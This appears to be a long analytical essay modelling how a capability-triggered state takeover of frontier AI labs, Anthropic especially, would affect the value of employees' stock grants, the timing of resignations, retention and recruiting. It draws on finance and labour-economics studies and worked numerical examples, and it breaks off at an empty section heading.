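How much an expected takeover takes off the value of a grant depends on how likely the takeover is and when it comes, as well as on the recovery rate. Suppose that the chance of a takeover in any one year is h and that the employee's recovery rate is c. She is due to receive shares worth A at the end of year t, and will sell them at once. The chance that no takeover has happened by then is (1 − h)^t. In that case she gets A, and otherwise she gets c × A, so on average the shares are worth:

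A × [(1 − h)^t + c × (1 − (1 − h)^t)]

An employee has a $2 million grant that vests in four equal parts, one at the end of each year, at a lab whose share price stays flat. The chance of a takeover each year (h) is 10%, and a takeover pays 40% of the equity's value (c). If she can sell each part when it vests, the first $500,000 is worth $470,000 on average, and the later parts are worth $443,000, $419,000 and $397,000, for a total of about $1.73 million. If she can't sell anything before the end of year four, all four parts carry four years of takeover risk, and the grant is worth about $1.59 million.

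The 10% and the 40% are illustrations, since nobody has good evidence for either number. The table shows what the same grant is worth under other assumptions.

| Yearly risk | Chance of a takeover within four years | Sold on vesting, 40% recovery | No sales before year four, 40% recovery | Sold on vesting, no recovery | No sales before year four, no recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
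| 5% | 19% | $1.86m | $1.78m | $1.76m | $1.63m |
| 10% | 34% | $1.73m | $1.59m | $1.55m | $1.31m |
| 20% | 59% | $1.51m | $1.29m | $1.18m | $0.82m |

The example grant would be worth $1.76 million instead of $1.73 million if it had a one-year cliff and then vested monthly, which is the schedule Financial Express reports for Krishna Rao's 14 million options at Anthropic.

A single recovery rate also obscures the difference between vested and unvested shares. In a full purchase under American law, the state would probably pay an employee the full price for her vested shares and nothing for her unvested ones. A takeover would then not reduce the value of shares that had already vested, so the grant would be worth $1.55 million whether she sold her shares immediately or held them. Restrictions on selling therefore cost her money only if she expects the state to underpay for her vested shares.

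The timing of a takeover matters about as much as the restrictions do. A 10% yearly risk amounts to a 34% chance over four years. The grant would be worth $1.59 million if all of that risk fell in the first year, before anything had vested, and $1.90 million if it all fell in the fourth, when three quarters of the grant would already have vested and been sold. An employee who knows the threshold can try to work out whether a takeover is more likely early or late.

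The flat share price is the least realistic part of the example. It assumes that whoever buys her shares after the first year pays the full $500,000 and ignores the risk of a later takeover. A buyer who saw the same risk as she does over the remaining three years would pay only $419,000. If buyers priced in that risk, the grant would be worth $1.59 million on average whether she sold early or held. The extra $140,000 in the first calculation comes from selling to people who are less worried than she is. Selling early would still make her wealth safer, which matters a lot to someone who has most of it in one company.

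### Why a capability threshold costs more than its probability suggests

The formula assumes that a lab's chance of being taken over doesn't depend on how well it is doing. But if a capability threshold triggers the takeover, the state takes over the labs that succeed.

Suppose that after four years a lab is worth half its present value (a 50% chance), the same as now (30%) or five times as much (20%). The average is 1.55 times the present value, a return of about 12% a year, which is roughly what an investor might want from a risky stock. Now suppose the lab reaches the takeover threshold only if its value rises fivefold. The table shows what shareholders end up with, as a multiple of the present value.

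| Outcome | Chance | No takeover | State pays 1 time present value | State pays 3 times | State pays 5 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab disappoints | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lab holds its value | 30% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lab breaks through | 20% | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | | 1.55 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.55 |
| Loss from the takeover | | | 52% | 26% | 0% |

A 20% chance of a takeover removes 52% of the shares' average value, even if the state pays shareholders what their shares are worth today. The breakthrough contributes 1.0 of the 1.55 average, almost two thirds, and the takeover removes most of that. A takeover that happened at random, with the same 20% chance, would remove 20% of the average value if the state paid nothing and 7% if it paid today's value.

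Recently granted stock options do even worse than shares. An option with an exercise price equal to today's share price pays off only if the lab breaks through. Compensation at the present value makes it worthless, and even three times that amount halves its average payoff. Older options are much more like shares. At Anthropic, where exercise prices average under 4% of the offer price, compensation at the present value would cost option holders about 53%.

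The usual measure of compensation in American courts would give five times the present value in this example, leaving employees with no loss on vested shares. Compensation as low as the present value would require something specific, such as a statute that values the lab on an earlier date, or a court that accepts that the lab's best models were worth little without a government permit. The 52% loss assumes that such low compensation is certain. If an employee thinks compensation at one and five times the present value is equally likely, her expected loss is 26%.

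A promise to pay the market price would not fully settle what a grant at a listed lab is worth. Just before a takeover, the share price mostly reflects what investors expect the state to pay. If they expect 1, the shares will trade near 1, and a state that pays the market price will pay 1. The Supreme Court's rule about ignoring the effects of a project is meant for this problem, but a judge applying it would have no market price to go by and would have to estimate what the shares would have sold for without the threshold.

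If investors agreed with the numbers in the table and expected compensation at the present value, the share price would roughly halve as soon as they believed the law would pass. People who already held shares or awards would bear that loss, but a lab could give new hires about twice as many units to make up for the lower price.

### How employees differ from investors

A pension fund that owns a thousand companies cares mainly about average returns. An employee may have most of her wealth in one company and also depend on it for her salary. In *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives*, Brian Hall and Kevin Murphy (2002) modeled how much guaranteed cash an executive would accept in place of her options. The amount is less than the options cost the company, and it falls further if she is more cautious or has more of her wealth in the company's stock.

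The same method works for the three outcomes above. Suppose an engineer has $1 million in savings and a grant worth $2 million at today's price. Assume that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to her when her wealth doubles, a common assumption in such models. The table gives the guaranteed sum she would accept in place of her grant, alongside the figures for an investor who cares only about the average payoff and for a colleague with $20 million in savings.

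| | Investor | Engineer with $1m in savings | Colleague with $20m in savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No takeover | $3.10m | $1.72m | $2.67m |
| Takeover if the lab breaks through; state pays the present value | $1.50m (−52%) | $1.40m (−18%) | $1.49m (−44%) |
| Takeover at random, 20% chance; state pays nothing | $2.48m (−20%) | $1.02m (−40%) | $2.08m (−22%) |

Even when no takeover is expected, the engineer values the grant at little more than half of its average payoff. But a capability threshold hurts her much less than it hurts the investor, because the dollars it takes away are ones she would receive only if she were already rich, when they matter least to her. She has more to fear from a takeover that could happen in any outcome and leave her with only her savings. A threshold tied to an accident, with poor compensation, might look more like that. Her colleague, who has $20 million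 after cashing out, reacts almost as the investor does, and so has proportionally more to lose from a capability threshold than she does.

This calculation assumes a cautious, well-informed person, and studies of real employees fit it only partly. In *The Value of Stock Options to Non-Executive Employees*, Kevin Hallock and Craig Olson (2006) inferred valuations from when staff at one large company exercised their options. Most seemed to value them above the Black-Scholes price, the standard estimate for a freely tradable option. Hodge, Rajgopal and Shevlin (2009) surveyed managers for *Do Managers Value Stock Options and Restricted Stock Consistent with Economic Theory?* and also found average valuations above the standard price. Perhaps the employees were optimistic about their companies or used rules of thumb that ignored the risk.

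None of the people in these studies expected a state takeover, so the studies give little guidance on how large a discount AI researchers would apply. But they are a reason not to assume that staff would do the arithmetic above. Some might keep valuing their grants at the last share price they had seen until the takeover was close.

An investor who fears a takeover can also hedge, for example by buying put options, which pay out when a share price falls. Companies commonly forbid their staff to bet against the company's stock, and lock-up agreements usually rule out hedging too. Hedging unvested shares is risky even where the company allows it. If an engineer sold borrowed shares as a hedge and then lost her job after the price rose, she would forfeit the unvested shares she had meant to cover the hedge with and still owe money on it.

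Exercising options before a takeover can be a sensible precaution, but taxes can turn it into a loss. An engineer who exercises 30,000 vested options at $20 when the shares are worth $50 pays the lab $600,000. In the United States, most options of this size also create wage income on exercise, so she might owe another $450,000 in tax on her $900,000 gain. She has then spent $1.05 million on shares worth $1.5 million. If she can't sell them and the state later pays 40% of that value, she gets back $600,000 and is $450,000 worse off than if she had let the options lapse. To break even, she needs the state to pay at least 70%. She can deduct the loss from other investment gains, but from only $3,000 of salary a year.

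The engineer with the $2 million grant also has to keep working to receive her shares. Suppose she has a 10% chance each year of leaving for reasons unconnected to a takeover, such as illness or dismissal. If she must still be employed on each vesting date to collect either shares or compensation, her grant is worth about $1.35 million instead of $1.73 million. But she earns her unvested shares month by month and can stop working for them by resigning, whereas an investor who bought shares outright has already spent the money.

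### What Anthropic's staff can sell, and when

Under the terms of Anthropic's listing, employees other than the founders can sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. IBTimes UK, citing the filing, also says the second release follows the annual results, but Mint says it follows the first quarterly results. Financial Express says the additional shares can be sold from the second full trading day after the announcement, probably early in 2027.

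After that, most employees can sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, in which they state in advance how many shares they will sell, at what price and on what date. According to Mint, they can set up a plan only during a five-day window around each quarterly earnings report. The federal insider-trading rule behind these plans then requires a wait of at least 30 days before the first sale, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60. Other large technology companies usually reserve such plans for senior executives and let everyone else trade freely outside blackout periods.

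The 10% is probably a percentage of a total that includes unvested awards. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the final prospectus released up to 315 million shares belonging to non-founder staff, directors and consultants on the first day, so the base must be about 3.15 billion. If the base includes all 2.8 billion outstanding options and RSUs, that would leave 350 million shares that these people own outright. If it included only vested awards, they would have to own around two billion shares outright, more than the seven founders combined. MarketWatch also notes that the company's total for shares under lock-up counts those it has yet to issue for options and RSUs.

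This makes the lock-up much looser for recent hires than it appears from the percentages. The table shows how many shares two hypothetical employees would still have at risk if each sold as much as she could at every opportunity. One has been at Anthropic since its early days and has 100,000 shares, all vested. The other joined in August 2025 with 48,000 options that vest over four years, so 15,000 had vested at the listing.

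| Date | Early employee | Recent hire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 19, 2026: listing | 90,000 (90%) | 43,200 (90%) |
| Mid-February 2027: after annual results | 55,000 (55%) | 30,000 (63%), all unvested |
| Mid-July 2027: first planned sales | 0 (0%) | 25,000 (52%), all unvested |
| Mid-November 2027: last lock-ups end | 0 (0%) | 21,000 (44%), all unvested |

The February and July dates are assumptions, because the published schedule does not show when the staff's last 55% is released. The table includes it in the largest release, of up to 3 billion shares. Financial Express places that release after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on May 17, the 180th day after the prospectus, whichever is earlier. An employee who set up a plan around then and waited 60 days could sell in mid-July. If her shares were instead in the final release, she might have to wait until November. The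 founders must keep most of their shares until then but can transfer up to 29% at the May release.

With the same 10% yearly risk and 40% recovery rate as before, the delays cost the early employee about 2.7% of the value of her shares, or about $230,000 of the $8.3 million they are worth at the offer price. A complete ban on sales for a year would have cost her 6%. The recent hire loses about 6% even under the actual terms, nearly all of it on unvested options, so vesting exposes her to much more risk than the lock-up does.

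The same is true of the staff as a whole. At the end of September, about $73 billion of the $119 billion paper gain on Anthropic's options had vested, according to figures in VCCircle. That proportion is higher than in June, and it lowers the estimate of the pool's unvested part from $155 billion to about $140 billion at the offer price, or just over three fifths of the total after exercise costs. Most of the RSUs vest over four years, and the company expects to book their remaining cost over about 2.1 years on average, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). If the average unit also has roughly that long left to vest, the risk in the example would reduce the value of the $85 billion of RSUs by about 12%, or $10 billion. If staff recovered nothing for unvested units, the reduction would be $17 billion.

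The trading plans matter more once a threshold is near. An employee who decides to sell just after a window has closed must wait about three months for the next one, then up to 60 days more. At a 10% yearly risk, the chance of a takeover in those five months is about 4%, but it could be many times higher if her lab were approaching the threshold. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that they can't change their sales plans on the morning they see a headline. That would include news of a takeover bill.

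Researchers who run capability tests have a further problem, because an employee can't lawfully set up a plan while she has inside information that would move the share price. A test result showing that the lab was about to cross the threshold would surely qualify. Sales under an existing plan could continue, so the safest course would be to schedule them well in advance, with her shares sold soon after vesting whatever the test results were. After 2027, an Anthropic employee who did this would come fairly close to the "sold on vesting" case. Staff at a private lab are nearer to the case with no sales before year four, apart from what they can sell in tender offers.

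Outside investors with less than 0.5% of the company can start selling on December 15, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026). If Congress took up a takeover bill in early January, these investors could sell some of their shares immediately, while an employee with 100,000 vested shares would have to keep at least 90,000 until after the annual results.

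So far, ordinary price swings have mattered far more to staff than any plausible takeover risk. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, fell as low as $73.85 on November 25 and closed at $126 on December 4, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report. Between that low and the December 4 close, the early employee's 90,000 locked shares gained $4.7 million, about twenty times what the lock-up costs her in the example. Swings that large would make it hard for staff to tell from the share price whether investors had begun to expect a takeover.

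## Who would leave before the threshold, and when?

An employee has a financial reason to stay at a lab as long as her pay there plus the retention value of her unvested equity exceeds her best outside offer. Her vested shares don't affect the comparison because she keeps them wherever she works.

The engineer has 18,000 units left to vest, and the share price is $50. For simplicity, this example assumes that the units vest quarterly, 3,000 at a time. Her salary is $400,000 a year, near the bottom of the range that Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* gives for Anthropic's staff software engineers. Over the next eighteen months she would earn $600,000 in salary and $900,000 in shares. A rival offers her $1.4 million for the same period, which is $100,000 less, so she stays.

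Now suppose a takeover would cancel her unvested units but not her salary. She would leave if the yearly risk of a takeover were above about 13%. At 10%, her units are worth $822,000 on average and she still stays, but at 20% they are worth $744,000 and she leaves.

This assumes she must accept the rival's offer now or lose it. If the offer will still be open in three months, she only has to decide whether to wait for the next vesting date. Waiting brings her $100,000 in salary and, if no takeover happens first, $150,000 in shares, compared with $233,000 from the rival. She should wait unless the chance of a takeover within the quarter is above 11%, or about 38% a year. So a moderate takeover risk would make her leave early only if she thought good offers wouldn't last.

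Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers think their expertise will command a premium for only a limited time, because AI systems may take over more of the work of building new models. Staff might also fear that the state would make it harder to leave after a takeover.

The clearest evidence that people leave when they have less to forfeit comes from an accounting change. In December 2004 American regulators adopted a rule requiring companies to count stock options as an expense, including unvested options from earlier years. Companies could avoid the charge on those older options by letting them vest immediately, and 723 did. Each company's deadline depended on when its financial year ended, which had nothing to do with its executives' plans. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) compares companies that had to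 act in 2005 with those that had until 2006. Departures rose first in the 2005 group and a year later in the other. When the fraction of options that vested early rose by one standard deviation, voluntary departures of chief executives increased from 5% to 21.2% a year, and turnover among a wider group of top executives increased from 8.8% to 21.3%. The average chief executive could now leave with an extra $0.8 million in options, which is close to what the engineer stands to forfeit.

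These executives received their equity early, whereas staff who expect a takeover think they will never receive theirs. Both groups have less to lose by resigning, but the executives also became richer, and some may have left because they could afford to stop working. If so, a takeover threshold would have a smaller effect than these figures indicate. Jochem and colleagues (2015) also warned in an earlier draft that the estimate applies only to companies whose decision depended on the deadline. Previous studies, which lacked such a natural experiment, had found no link between unvested equity and executive departures.

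### Why resignations would cluster

If the engineer is going to leave, the best time is the day after a vesting date. Leaving a day before that date would mean giving up $150,000 that she could collect by waiting one more day. Once those shares have vested, she would have to wait a whole quarter for the next $150,000 and risk a takeover in the meantime.

Employees delay quitting until their equity vests even when nobody expects a takeover. Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, found that the quitting rate of option holders rose by 88% to 239% shortly after their options vested. They estimated that people had put off leaving by three to five months. The increase appeared only in voluntary departures and was larger among people with more valuable options. Executives do the same with larger grants. Angela Ahrendts, the chief executive of Burberry, announced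 in 2013 that she was leaving for Apple but stayed almost another year, until an £8 million grant had vested.

Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, found a similar delay in departures after companies made large option grants to ordinary staff. Annual turnover was about 2 percentage points lower for three years. At a company that usually loses 20% of its staff a year and gives options to half its staff, that means a drop of about a fifth among the recipients. In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, 87% of the reduction reversed.

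They also found that grants reduced turnover only if the stock market had done well since the grant date. An expected takeover would lower the value of unvested equity much as a bad market does, so this finding is good evidence that equity would do less to retain staff. But a bad market also reduces what other employers offer, whereas a threshold that applied to one lab would not.

Departures could also cluster after chances to sell shares, especially among people with options. People who leave often have only about three months to exercise vested options before they lapse. Exercising 30,000 options could cost the engineer $1.05 million. A tender offer lets her raise that money by selling some of the shares, so she can more easily afford to resign in the weeks after one. A lab can reduce this effect by letting former employees sell too, as Anthropic did in its 2025 buyback, according to The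 Decoder.

### A date, a test or an official's decision

If the government announced a fixed takeover date, retention values would change that day, because units due to vest after the takeover would no longer count towards them. Suppose the date is nine months away and the law cancels unvested units. The table compares three employees at a share price of $50.

| Employee | Unvested equity | Part that vests before the takeover |
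| --- | --- | --- |
| New hire, one month into a one-year cliff, 20,000 units | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Engineer, thirty months in | $900,000 | $450,000 |
| Early employee, everything vested | $0 | $0 |

The new hire loses the most and has no reason to turn down any offer that beats her salary. The early employee could already leave without forfeiting anything, so she has stayed for some other reason, and the announcement doesn't change her position. If the engineer expects demand for her skills to hold up, she is better off staying for three more vesting dates and then leaving.

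Many of her colleagues would be making the same plan, and rivals have a limited number of openings. Leaving one quarter early would cost her $17,000, the difference between what she earns at the lab and what the rival would pay. If she expected the rush to make offers even 1.2% worse, she would be better off leaving before it. Others could then reason the same way about the quarter before that. A fixed date might bring many departures well before the takeover, and rivals could encourage this with offers that expire quickly.

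When the threshold is a capability test, nobody knows the date of the takeover, but some employees can see it coming. If a result suggested a 50% chance of crossing the threshold within the quarter, the expected value of the engineer's next vesting would fall from $150,000 to $75,000, and she would leave. But a lab close to the threshold is probably doing very well. If its shares had doubled to $100, her next vesting would be worth $300,000, and the same outside offer would look better only if the chance of a takeover that quarter exceeded 56%. That offer would probably have improved too, since rivals would pay more for people who had just built a breakthrough model. A lab's success raises both the risk and the reward of staying, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

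If the decision is up to officials, employees have only political news to go on. Resignations would probably follow speeches, hearings and appointments, and staff would agree less about how worried to be. Another drawback of discretion for the state is that an official who saw good researchers leaving could bring the takeover forward to stop the loss. Employees who expected that would want to leave before their colleagues, much as depositors rush to take out their money when they think a bank is about to freeze withdrawals.

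### The most able people tend to go first

Once a threshold has made unvested equity a weaker reason for everyone to stay, who leaves depends mainly on who has good offers. In *Talent in Distressed Firms*, Baghai, Silva and colleagues (2021) studied who left Swedish companies heading for bankruptcy. Sweden used to test nearly all young men for military service, assessing their reasoning and, through an interview with a psychologist, traits such as persistence and initiative. The researchers linked these scores to employment records at 2,448 companies that went bankrupt between 2003 and 2011, and matched each company with a similar one that survived.

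In the three years before a bankruptcy, workers were 6.7 percentage points more likely to leave in a given year than they would otherwise have been. The increase was 4.2 points larger for the top 5% of scorers in each company than for their colleagues. That gap shrinks to 2 points in a stricter comparison of people at the same company in the same year. The companies hired able workers at about the same rate as before, so they didn't replace the people they lost.

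The departures seem to have been voluntary, because Swedish law makes all but the smallest companies dismiss their newest workers first, and the high scorers did not leave in that order. The study also separates financial trouble from trouble with a company's products. When exchange rates moved against Swedish exporters, the most able workers became more likely to leave companies with heavy debts than companies with light ones. People with good prospects elsewhere apparently reacted to danger to the company even when its line of work was still sound. Staff at a successful lab near a threshold are in the same position.

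These failed companies also differ greatly from an AI lab facing a state takeover. A bankrupt company stops paying wages, whereas a state that took over a lab would presumably want to keep its researchers employed. Half of the companies had 18 or fewer employees five years before they failed, and the study's main results cover only men. The study is therefore better evidence about who leaves first, and how early, than about how many AI researchers would leave.

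A change of owner can also drive good people out of a thriving company. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2011) compared companies that listed on the stock market with companies that filed to list but withdrew. A company may withdraw because of its own problems, so he relied on swings in the Nasdaq index in the two months after filing, which affected whether a listing went ahead but had little to do with the quality of a company's research. The sample covered almost 2,000 companies between 1985 and 2003, according to Andrews (2013).

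Inventors were 18% more likely to leave within five years if their company went public than if it stayed private. At companies that went public, the inventors who left had produced patents that were cited more often than those of the inventors who stayed. The reverse was true at companies that stayed private. The companies that went public also hired many more new inventors, which made up for part of the loss.

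Inventors may leave after a listing because it makes them rich enough to do so, or because pressure from shareholders makes managers more cautious. Fewer inventors left where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had more protection from that pressure, which suggests that managers' caution was at least part of the reason. If so, researchers who expected cautious managers after a takeover might leave even with full compensation for their shares. But Bernstein measured departures after the change of owner, so his results can't show how many people would leave in advance.

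His findings also suggest that Anthropic will lose some researchers after its November 2026 listing, whatever the government does. If Congress set a threshold in 2027, just as staff became free to sell most of their shares, it would be hard to tell which departures the threshold had caused.

### How departures could cause more departures

If departures push the share price down, they reduce what the remaining staff would forfeit by leaving. For the engineer who faces a 10% yearly takeover risk, staying is worth only $22,000 more than leaving, and a 3% fall in the share price would change her mind. If every ten resignations lower the price enough to cause four more, those four cause another one or two, and the total settles at about seventeen. If every ten cause ten or more, resignations continue until the only people left are those with poor outside offers or very large grants.

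Investors react to sudden departures. In the study of early vesting, Jochem and colleagues found that shares fell by 1.5% around the announcement that a chief executive was leaving, an average loss of $29 million. The companies then took 106 days longer than others to find a permanent replacement. They also raised the remaining executives' pay by 11%, which is one way to prevent further exits. According to the draft, voluntary departures had no effect on share prices at companies that had not let options vest early, probably because those executives had planned their exits earlier.

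One researcher's resignation would usually move a lab's share price far less than a chief executive's would, and the change would usually be much smaller than the ordinary swings in AI valuations. In October 2026, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. A resignation's effect on the price would probably be enough by itself to start a run of departures only at a lab where many people were already close to leaving.

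Resignations could do more damage through what they reveal. The researchers who run capability tests can't lawfully trade on the results, but they can resign. If a testing team of twenty normally loses two people a year, three would leave in the same month by chance less than once in a thousand months. Colleagues would notice three departures in a month, and so would investors if the resignations became public, even if nobody disclosed a test score.

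Anyone who reads a group departure as a sign that a takeover is near might be wrong, because people often leave together when a rival hires a whole team or when they are following a manager. Even a false alarm would lower the share price and could persuade others to leave.

Baghai and colleagues suggest that able workers may leave early because their jobs let them see trouble coming. They also point out that these workers can wait longer, since they find new work easily. In the Swedish data, able workers did leave earlier, but the data don't show whether they knew more than everyone else.

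### When a threshold would keep people in their jobs

All of this assumes that unvested equity is worth nothing after a takeover. A law could instead provide full payment for unvested units, on condition that the employee still worked at the lab on the day of the takeover. The engineer would collect $900,000 at once if the takeover came, instead of waiting eighteen months for it. With an 11% chance of a takeover in the coming quarter, staying would be worth $333,000 on average over that quarter, $100,000 more than the rival would pay her. Her incentive to stay would grow as the threshold approached.

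Far less than full payment would keep her. If the rival's offer will wait, the takeover risk in the next quarter threatens only the $150,000 due at the next vesting date. A promise to pay that amount, a sixth of her unvested equity, would cancel the effect of the risk. If the offer is about to expire and the yearly risk is 20%, she needs to recover about 36%.

She would also have to believe the promise, so it would need to be in the law itself. A generous payout would postpone the resignations. Many executives whose options vested early left within about a year, and a lab's staff might do the same once the state had paid them. Full payment would also give some employees a reason to want the lab to cross the threshold soon.

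### Hallard's scenario

In the 2026 essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, describes how departures might unfold. The essay is a thought experiment that starts from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In it, the government puts increasing pressure on one lab, and there is no announced threshold.

When the government forces the lab to produce a version of its model without the refusals that the military dislikes, nobody leaves at first. Employees stop working late and write more paperwork to protect themselves, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four important people resign within a month, probably senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. The forced change affects their work most directly, and they have strong convictions and enough money to give up their unvested shares. The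 lab has to reorganize its research teams, which slows down its other work.

Investors begin to price in political risk. The lab struggles to raise money for the computing power it has promised to buy, and the government rescues it in return for board seats. By then the share price has fallen below the exercise price of the employees' options. The people who joined for the money start looking for other jobs, and competitors recruit them. The government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

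The studies fit parts of this. Bernstein found that inventors who stayed after their company went public produced patents of 48% lower quality, measured by citations, so people can become less productive without resigning. The Swedish evidence supports the idea that a lab loses some of its best people first. But it sorts workers by ability rather than conviction, so it can't confirm that safety researchers would be the first to leave.

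The evidence for the later wave of money-driven departures is more direct. *Underwater stock options drive top executives turnover* (2008) describes research by Benjamin Dunford, Derek Oler and John Boudreau, which found that executives at listed American companies between 1996 and 2006 were more likely to leave voluntarily the further the share price fell below their options' exercise price. At Anthropic, though, the share price would have to fall by about 96% from the offer price to put the average option underwater, and RSUs can't go underwater. Most employees would find a rival's offer more attractive long before the price fell that far.

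An announced threshold could also change the order of departures. In Hallard's scenario, the money-driven staff leave last because their equity loses its value only after the first staff resign and investors pull back. A published threshold with poor compensation would cut the value of unvested equity immediately. A new hire who joined for the money and hadn't reached her vesting cliff might then leave before any safety researcher did.

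Hallard adds that employees may lose this power over time. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one that has automated most of its research might depend on 15 executives, whom a government could manage much more easily. In that case the same threshold would cause less damage a few years from now.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest thing to a real test, but we can learn little from it. No count of departures during the dispute appears to be public. Low (2026) records that in March 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had the best retention in the industry and had lost only two employees to Meta, while OpenAI had lost several dozen. But Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* had already reported two departures to Meta in the summer of 2025, months before the dispute, so Amodei's figure doesn't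 show how the dispute affected retention. The State of AI describes one employee who joined in 2026 for the company's safety reputation and then resigned, but he spoke of pressure from competitors.

In May 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic's rate implies that about 11% of staff leave each year. At that baseline, a lab with 5,000 employees would lose about 46 a month, so outsiders could easily miss a dozen extra resignations.

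Even a good count would test only the first part of Hallard's scenario. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands, so its safety researchers did not have to build a model they objected to. The refusal also won the support of more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who backed the company in court (Nolan 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

The staff's equity did not lose value either. The Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026). In December 2025 Anthropic was discussing an investment that would value it at more than $300 billion, according to Patria.cz's *Anthropic plánuje v příštím roce IPO*. Its last funding round before the listing valued it at $965 billion, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Employees who cared mainly about money had much more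 to lose by leaving after the dispute than before it.

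## Could the labs still recruit?

A lab that loses researchers over a takeover threshold can satisfy their replacements more easily than it could satisfy the people who left. New hires don't hold any equity yet, so the lab can set the size of their grants after the share price has fallen.

Suppose a lab offers new researchers $2 million in RSUs. At $100 a share, that is 20,000 units. The government then announces a threshold and the price falls to $70. A researcher who joined the week before now has units worth $1.4 million, while one who joins the week after gets 28,571 units worth $2 million. If $70 is a fair price given the risk, the newcomer is no worse off than without the threshold, and the people who held shares or awards at the announcement bear the entire loss.

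The lab has to issue about 43% more shares for each hire. With a billion shares outstanding and a thousand such hires a year, new grants would add 2.9% to the share count each year instead of 2%. This would dilute existing holders by slightly less than one extra percentage point a year, which is small compared with a 30% fall in price. Investors who expected this dilution would already have factored it into the $70 share price.

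Employees who joined before the announcement would cost the lab more than new hires. A researcher who joined earlier would now have a grant worth $600,000 less than that of a new hire doing the same job, and she could close the gap by moving to a rival and negotiating a new grant at current prices. The lab would probably have to top up her award to keep her. At Anthropic, unvested employee equity was worth roughly $140 billion at the offer price, so making up for a 30% fall would take about $42 billion in new awards.

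### When the share price is a poor guide

Resizing grants works only if the share price reflects the risk that the new hire faces. If the state paid shareholders in full but paid nothing for unvested units, the price might hardly move, and a lab that relied on it would see no need for bigger grants. Yet at a 10% yearly risk of a takeover, her $2 million grant would be worth only about $1.55 million. The lab would have to calculate the increase itself, and restoring the grant's value would take about 29% more units. The lab could afford them, because units that lapse don't dilute anyone, so the larger grant would still cost shareholders $2 million on average.

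At private labs the price may also be months out of date. In late November 2026, when Anthropic was trading below its offer price, private AI companies were still raising money at high valuations, according to Newcomer's *VC Funding Keeps Flowing*. One founder estimated that a downturn has to last about nine months before investment funds start to doubt that they can raise their next fund, and only then do private prices give way. Something similar happened in 2022, when private funding dried up well after technology shares had begun to fall. (Waiting isn't always a mistake. Anthropic's shares were far above the offer price again by December 4.)

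Investors might react faster to a takeover law than to a slump, since a law is a single event with a date. But if a lab kept pricing grants at $100 while well-informed candidates thought the shares were worth $70, those candidates would value a $2 million offer at $1.4 million. The lab could grant more units without waiting for a new funding round, though investors might suspect the managers no longer believed in the price.

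Candidates must also trust the state to keep its terms. Someone who joins in January 2027 on a four-year schedule needs the compensation rules to stay in place through a presidential election and two congressional ones. If Congress lowers the threshold or cuts the compensation after she joins, the lab can't resize her grant as it could for a new hire, so she will bear the loss, as colleagues hired before her bore the first one. The share price gives candidates little help in judging a promise to pay for unvested units, because investors have almost no stake in that promise.

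### Capped gains and cautious candidates

A state takeover triggered by a capability threshold removes the outcomes in which a lab does best, and those outcomes attract many people to start-ups. A bigger equity grant can make up for the loss in expected value, but it can't restore the chance of a fortune.

In the earlier three-outcome example, a takeover after a breakthrough cut the shares' average value by 52% if compensation was set at the present value. If the share price fell by the same percentage, the lab could offer 2.07 times as many units. A grant that would have paid $1 million (a 50% chance), $2 million (30%) or $10 million (20%) would pay $2.1 million in the bad outcome and $4.1 million in the other two. The average would still be $3.1 million.

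The table shows the guaranteed sum that each of two candidates would accept in place of the grant, using the same assumptions as before about how cautious they are. In the last row, a takeover has a 20% chance regardless of how well the lab does, the state pays nothing, and the lab offers 25% more units because its share price has fallen by 20%.

| | Engineer with $1m in savings | Colleague with $20m in savings |
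| --- | --- | --- |
| No threshold, original grant | $1.72m | $2.67m |
| Takeover if the lab breaks through, resized grant | $2.84m | $3.05m |
| Takeover at random, resized grant | $1.18m | $2.52m |

Both candidates would rather join after the announcement of the capability threshold than before it, since the resized grant depends much less on luck. Optimists would prefer the original grant. Someone who thought the lab had a 50% chance of a breakthrough and a 20% chance of disappointing would expect $5.8 million from the original grant and $3.7 million from the resized one. People who apply to frontier labs are presumably more confident than most that a breakthrough is coming, so many of them could be optimists in this sense.

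A takeover that could come at any time is harder to offset, because the engineer dislikes the risk far more than investors do. To make her as well off as before, the lab would have to offer 2.35 times the original number of units, nearly doubling the average cost to shareholders. Cash would be cheaper. The calculation overstates her caution somewhat, because it includes her savings but not her expected future salary.

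### How applicants react to risky employers

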